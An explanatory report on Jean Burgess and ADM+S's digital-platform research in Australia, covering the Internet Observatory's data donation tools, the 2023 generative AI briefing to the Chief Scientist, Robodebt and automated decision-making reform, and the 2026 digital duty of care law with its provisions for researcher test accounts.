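A phone that records its own screen is a privacy risk because the screen also shows bank balances and private messages. The advertising toolkit looks for advertisements on the phone itself and deletes everything else before uploading anything. According to Mamaev and colleagues, about one in every 10,000 donated items is not an advertisement, and researchers remove these later. This rate does not measure how many advertisements the app misses.

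When participants donate downloaded histories, a program on their device removes sensitive information before the upload. Participants can review, pause or withdraw their donations, and researchers need approval from an ethics committee before they collect anything. These measures do not protect the researchers, and the project plan treats legal threats from internet companies as a significant risk.

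#### Progress and what comes next

ADM+S's *The Australian Internet Observatory* (2025), a progress report from October, counted 15 staff at the six universities. Before the federal election that May, researchers had used the mobile toolkit to examine political advertisements from third parties, some of which posed as grassroots campaigns. A tool for archiving websites was in testing.

The AIO Platform, the main online workspace for outside researchers, was due by December 2025 under the original plan, but in May 2026 the Australian Internet Observatory's *2026 Mid-Point Co-Design Overview* (2026) gave August 2026 as its launch date. On the platform, researchers can set up projects and explore the results without writing code. The Observatory also has a donation system online that lets a researcher define what to collect and send participants a link. This could make a small study much cheaper,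 since a sociologist with 30 volunteers would no longer need to hire a programmer.

The project's current funding runs until May 2028, so it should outlast ADM+S, whose term probably ends in 2027. The AIO asked for a second phase in its response to the Australian Department of Education's *2026 NRI Roadmap Survey*, which will inform decisions about national research infrastructure. It wants to collect data from smart devices as well as platforms, and to train language models on Australian material. It also proposes simulated platforms, where researchers could test how misinformation spreads without exposing real users to it.

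ADM+S supported the request in its own submission to the Australian Department of Education and reported rapid take-up of the existing tools, but it gave no figures. It also created the facility, so it is not a neutral judge. If the second phase goes ahead, the AIO may start charging researchers to recover some of its costs. Mamaev and colleagues warn that fees could shut out the people the AIO was meant to help, since only researchers at well-funded universities could afford them.

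## Generative AI and advice to Australian governments

The researchers behind the observatories also advise governments. Burgess contributed most directly in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when the federal government wanted a quick expert briefing on the technology.

### The report to the Chief Scientist

Burgess wrote the briefing with Julian Thomas, the anthropologist Genevieve Bell and the computer scientist Shazia Sadiq. It was a Rapid Response Information Report, a short summary of evidence that Australia's Chief Scientist arranges when ministers need answers quickly. According to ADM+S, the report had 24 expert contributors and seven peer reviewers, including some of the centre's own researchers.

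The government asked what opportunities and risks large language models and multimodal foundation models would bring over the next two, five and ten years. It also asked how other advanced economies had responded since ChatGPT appeared. A large language model learns from huge amounts of text and produces new text, while a multimodal model also handles material such as images and sound.

*Generative AI* (2023), a summary report by the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE), considered the possible benefits and harms of widespread adoption and whether Australia's plans and laws were adequate. It also considered the effects of countries competing over AI and regulating it differently.

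Burgess and her co-authors warned that a few large companies, most of them American, controlled the resources needed to build these models, and that Australia's own capacity in language models was relatively weak. These two problems make each other worse. If a hospital builds a service on a foreign company's model, the company can raise the price or change how the model behaves, and the hospital may have no local alternative. Australia can regulate how the hospital uses the model much more easily than how the company makes it.

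The report's technical assessments are out of date, since they describe the models of early 2023 and the first of its three time horizons passed in 2025. Its warning about ownership has held up better because it depends on who can afford to build the models rather than on what the models can do.

There is good evidence that the government used the report. On 1 June 2023, it released the report with a discussion paper, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, which it described as building on the report and used to ask the public whether Australia needed new rules. This shows only that the report helped start a debate. The government proposed mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI in September 2024, then chose in its National AI Plan of December 2025 to rely mainly on existing laws. Neither decision can be confidently traced to the four authors.

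### Burgess's account of generative AI

In 2024 Burgess gave the annual Steve Jones lecture at the International Communication Association conference, on what generative AI means for people who study media. *The Critical Role of Communication and Media Research* (2024) is a set of notes on the lecture that Axel Bruns published on his website, snurb.info, so the wording is his. He seems to have added his own opinion at the start, that artificial general intelligence is a technology "always just around the corner", but the argument that follows appears to be hers.

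Burgess said that older AI systems mostly analysed things and made decisions about them, while newer ones also express, communicate and act. A spam filter decides whether an email is spam. A chatbot can write the email, and an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, can send it and deal with the reply. Agents were at an early stage when she gave the lecture. By late 2026 they could often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, so this part of the lecture has held up well.

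Burgess also argued that generative AI was becoming part of the media environment, and that AI services were starting to work as media platforms. This could strengthen the companies that already dominate or disrupt how they make money. Advertising had paid for free online search for decades, but Google was signalling that it might charge for AI search, and it already sold a premium AI subscription. Other companies were building AI chips into laptops and phones. Kevin Witzenberger, who works in Burgess's lab, and Michael Richardson of UNSW later found a similar pattern at Microsoft, which raised its prices after a year of adding generative AI to its products.

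Burgess had four sets of questions for researchers, about the economics of generative AI, the regulation it needs, the skills and access people need to benefit from it, and how outsiders can see and understand what it does. The observatories were built to address the last of these problems, which she expected to get harder because companies were restricting access to data and generative AI gave advertisers new ways to target people.

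In the lecture, Burgess was more hopeful about what researchers could do. She argued that generative AI was still unsettled, so people who study it could help shape it. She gave the iPhone as an example of how quickly a technology can change. It had no App Store at launch, and some critics dismissed it as a rather dumb device. Outside developers later made it far more useful, and Apple became a platform company.

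The example is good evidence that early judgements about a technology can be badly wrong, but weaker evidence that outsiders can shape a technology, because Apple decided whether to have an App Store and set its rules. Researchers who want to influence AI companies usually have less to offer them than app developers had to offer Apple, so they have good reason to take their findings to governments as well.

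### Catastrophic risk

Burgess does not appear to have said publicly whether she thinks AI could cause a catastrophe. The website of her QUT GenAI Lab features an article from The Conversation titled "Does AI pose an existential risk?", but the views in it belong to the experts who were asked.

The article cites Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate, who has put the chance that AI will lead to human extinction at 10–20%. If he is even roughly right, studying how people use today's chatbots leaves out the most important question. Burgess said in her lecture that companies and governments are making decisions about generative AI now that will be harder to change later. She did not offer this as a reply to the extinction concern, but it partly answers it by giving a reason to study present systems. The worst risks may still not be visible in those systems.

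### What the GenAI Lab studies

The lab combines technical work with research on society and culture. In one study of the scholarly record, Aaron Snoswell, Witzenberger and the doctoral student Rayane El Masri investigated a meaningless phrase, "vegetative electron microscopy", that kept appearing in scientific papers. They traced it to an error in AI training data, and called such errors "digital fossils". A model trained on a phrase like this can reproduce it in new papers, which may then become training data.

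Michelle Riedlinger leads the project on academic writing and publishing that began in 2025, working with Burgess and Snoswell. The subject is awkward for universities because they judge researchers largely by their publications, and it has become harder to know how much of a paper its authors wrote.

Burgess has also written about watermarking for general readers, with Elif Buse Doyuran of the lab and a colleague from RMIT. A watermark is a hidden signal that software can detect in AI-generated material. Google's SynthID tool recognises only content made with Google's own models, so a picture in which it finds no watermark could still come from another company's model. One concern behind the Generative Authenticity project is that an editor could mistake such a result for proof of authenticity.

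The lab also teaches. At a summer school, Snoswell had students act out the inner workings of a transformer, the design behind most language models, in a role-playing exercise inspired by board games.

### Automated decisions in government

Robodebt, the best-known Australian case of automated decision-making going wrong, was a welfare debt scheme that did not use generative AI. The government took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight. Someone who worked full time for six months and then claimed unemployment benefits could seem to have hidden half their income. The government then asked them to repay money they did not owe.

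At least 450,000 people were wrongly assessed as owing money, according to independent MP Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), a press article on her website. In 2023, a royal commission found that the scheme was unlawful and called on the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services.

Progress on regulating automated decision-making (ADM) in federal agencies has been slow. The Attorney-General's Department ran a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In July 2026, Pollock reported in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026) that the government had listed the framework, which was still only planned, among its AI safety priorities, with the Attorney-General in charge.

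Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) describes it as requiring transparency, human oversight and a right of review wherever federal agencies automate decisions, including in aged care and disability support. The government seemed unlikely to support the bill because it was developing its own safeguards, and a spokesperson for the Attorney-General said consultations were continuing. No general framework existed at that point, more than three years after the royal commission reported.

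In the meantime, the law limits what agencies can automate. Under the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which is for officials preparing new laws, a system that itself makes an administrative decision under legislation needs express legislative authority and must meet the ordinary legal standards of fairness, rationality and transparency. The guidance warns that an automated system can produce many inaccurate decisions in a short time, which is much of what happened under Robodebt.

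But Parliament could authorise a system without requiring anyone to tell people that a computer had decided their case, or to let them request a human review. A framework like Chaney's would apply those protections generally.

Privacy law will soon cover part of the gap. From 10 December 2026, organisations, including federal agencies, must explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that could significantly affect people. LSJ (2026), the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, reported that in June the privacy regulator was working on guidance about transparency in these decisions. A welfare recipient can learn from a privacy policy that software is used in certain kinds of decisions, but not why the software rejected their claim.

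This is the centre's core subject, and the protections in Chaney's bill resemble those James Meese wanted in 2021, when he called for platforms to give reasons and allow appeals. It is unclear how much the centre's work has influenced the government's plans.

### The digital duty of care

Platform regulation has moved much faster. On 25 November 2026, Parliament passed a law that gives online services a "digital duty of care", requiring them to take steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The law covers games, apps and AI chatbots, among other services, according to *Australia passes online safety law* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by the American network ABC News.

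While the government was still drafting the law, Burgess's collaborators Carah, Weatherall and Angus (2026) argued in *Australia wants a ‘digital duty of care’* that it would need independent checks. They pointed out that independent agencies measured the audiences of twentieth-century broadcasters, whereas platforms control the data and report on their own performance. Without observability, they argued, nobody would know whether the duty of care was working.

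They wanted the law to do three things:

- protect researchers doing legitimate public-interest work from retaliation by platforms
- require platforms to give researchers meaningful data, with no limits on publishing the results
- give Australians stronger rights to download their own data and donate it to research

They also wanted platforms to keep trusted information, such as public health advice, in people's feeds. Nicholas Carah and Daniel Angus had worked with Burgess on the Ad Observatory, and Kimberlee Weatherall is a law professor at the University of Sydney. They wrote under their own names in The Conversation, so the article is not a formal submission from ADM+S, and Burgess did not sign it.

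#### Test accounts and access to data

The Australian Government's draft *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), published in September, would let approved researchers test online services using false identities, known as "sock puppets". Many platforms forbid fake accounts, but the draft would override any contract or policy that prevents researchers from using them. It would also protect researchers from being sued for what they do with these identities in good faith.

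This would allow experiments that donated data cannot support. A researcher could set up two accounts that differ only in the age given, play the same videos on both, and record what the platform recommends to each. If only the younger account started to receive videos about extreme dieting, age would be the likely reason, whereas two real volunteers would differ in many other ways. Researchers would still need volunteers to learn what Australians actually see, because a fake account only imitates a person.

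The draft allows researchers to create accounts, record what they see and test how a service responds. They may interact with other users only as far as necessary to stop the platform closing the account. The online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, may also use false identities, and the draft expressly permits it to generate material with AI through them. The draft doesn't expressly give researchers the same permission. Its list of what they may do is not exhaustive, but a researcher testing whether a chatbot would produce harmful images for a supposed 14-year-old might want clearer permission.

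The draft lets the government make rules that require platforms to give researchers data, including which data is covered and how researchers apply for it. Platforms could charge up to their reasonable costs for access, which would raise the same problem for poorly funded researchers as fees at the Australian Internet Observatory would.

The draft therefore partly meets the first two of Carah and colleagues' requests. Only employees of Australian universities can become approved researchers. This excludes journalists and community groups, whom Carah and colleagues also wanted to involve, and possibly doctoral students not employed by a university. An ethics committee must approve the research, which must also relate to matters covered by online safety law. A study of companies that exaggerate how green they are might therefore not qualify, although the Ad Observatory has supported one.

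The protection from lawsuits is also narrow, because it covers only false identities. A platform could still threaten to sue over a project like the Ad Observatory, which relied on volunteers' real accounts. The draft's part on research gives users no new right to download or donate their data. Carah and colleagues' third request was for such a right, and it was the request most useful to data donation projects.

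They had also objected to reports in which platforms assess themselves by their own standards. Under the draft, the Commissioner can choose the questions and benchmarks and require a report every six to 24 months. The platform still supplies the answers, but researchers with test accounts or data could check some of them.

#### From draft to law

The similarity between the article and the draft does not show that the article influenced the draft. The draft appeared only two months after the article, and European law already gave researchers some access to platform data. An official document that cites Carah and colleagues' work as a reason for the provisions would be better evidence.

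The bill still included provisions for test accounts and data access when it reached the Senate. In November, the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) listed both among the bill's key provisions. The government then made a deal with the Greens, whose votes it needed, but the main changes reported from it concerned other matters. Both provisions are therefore probably in the law as passed, though the details may differ from the September draft.

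The deal raised the maximum penalty from A$109 million to 5% of a company's global revenue. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) also reported that platforms will have to let users turn off algorithms, and quoted RMIT law lecturer Tina Popa on a new right to sue social media companies that harm people. Someone who sues will need evidence of how a platform's design caused the harm, and independent research could help provide it.

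If the law follows the draft, researchers will not be able to demand data until the government makes rules on who qualifies and what platforms must hand over. The US ambassador, David Brat, warned that the law would push platforms to censor lawful speech, and the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election.
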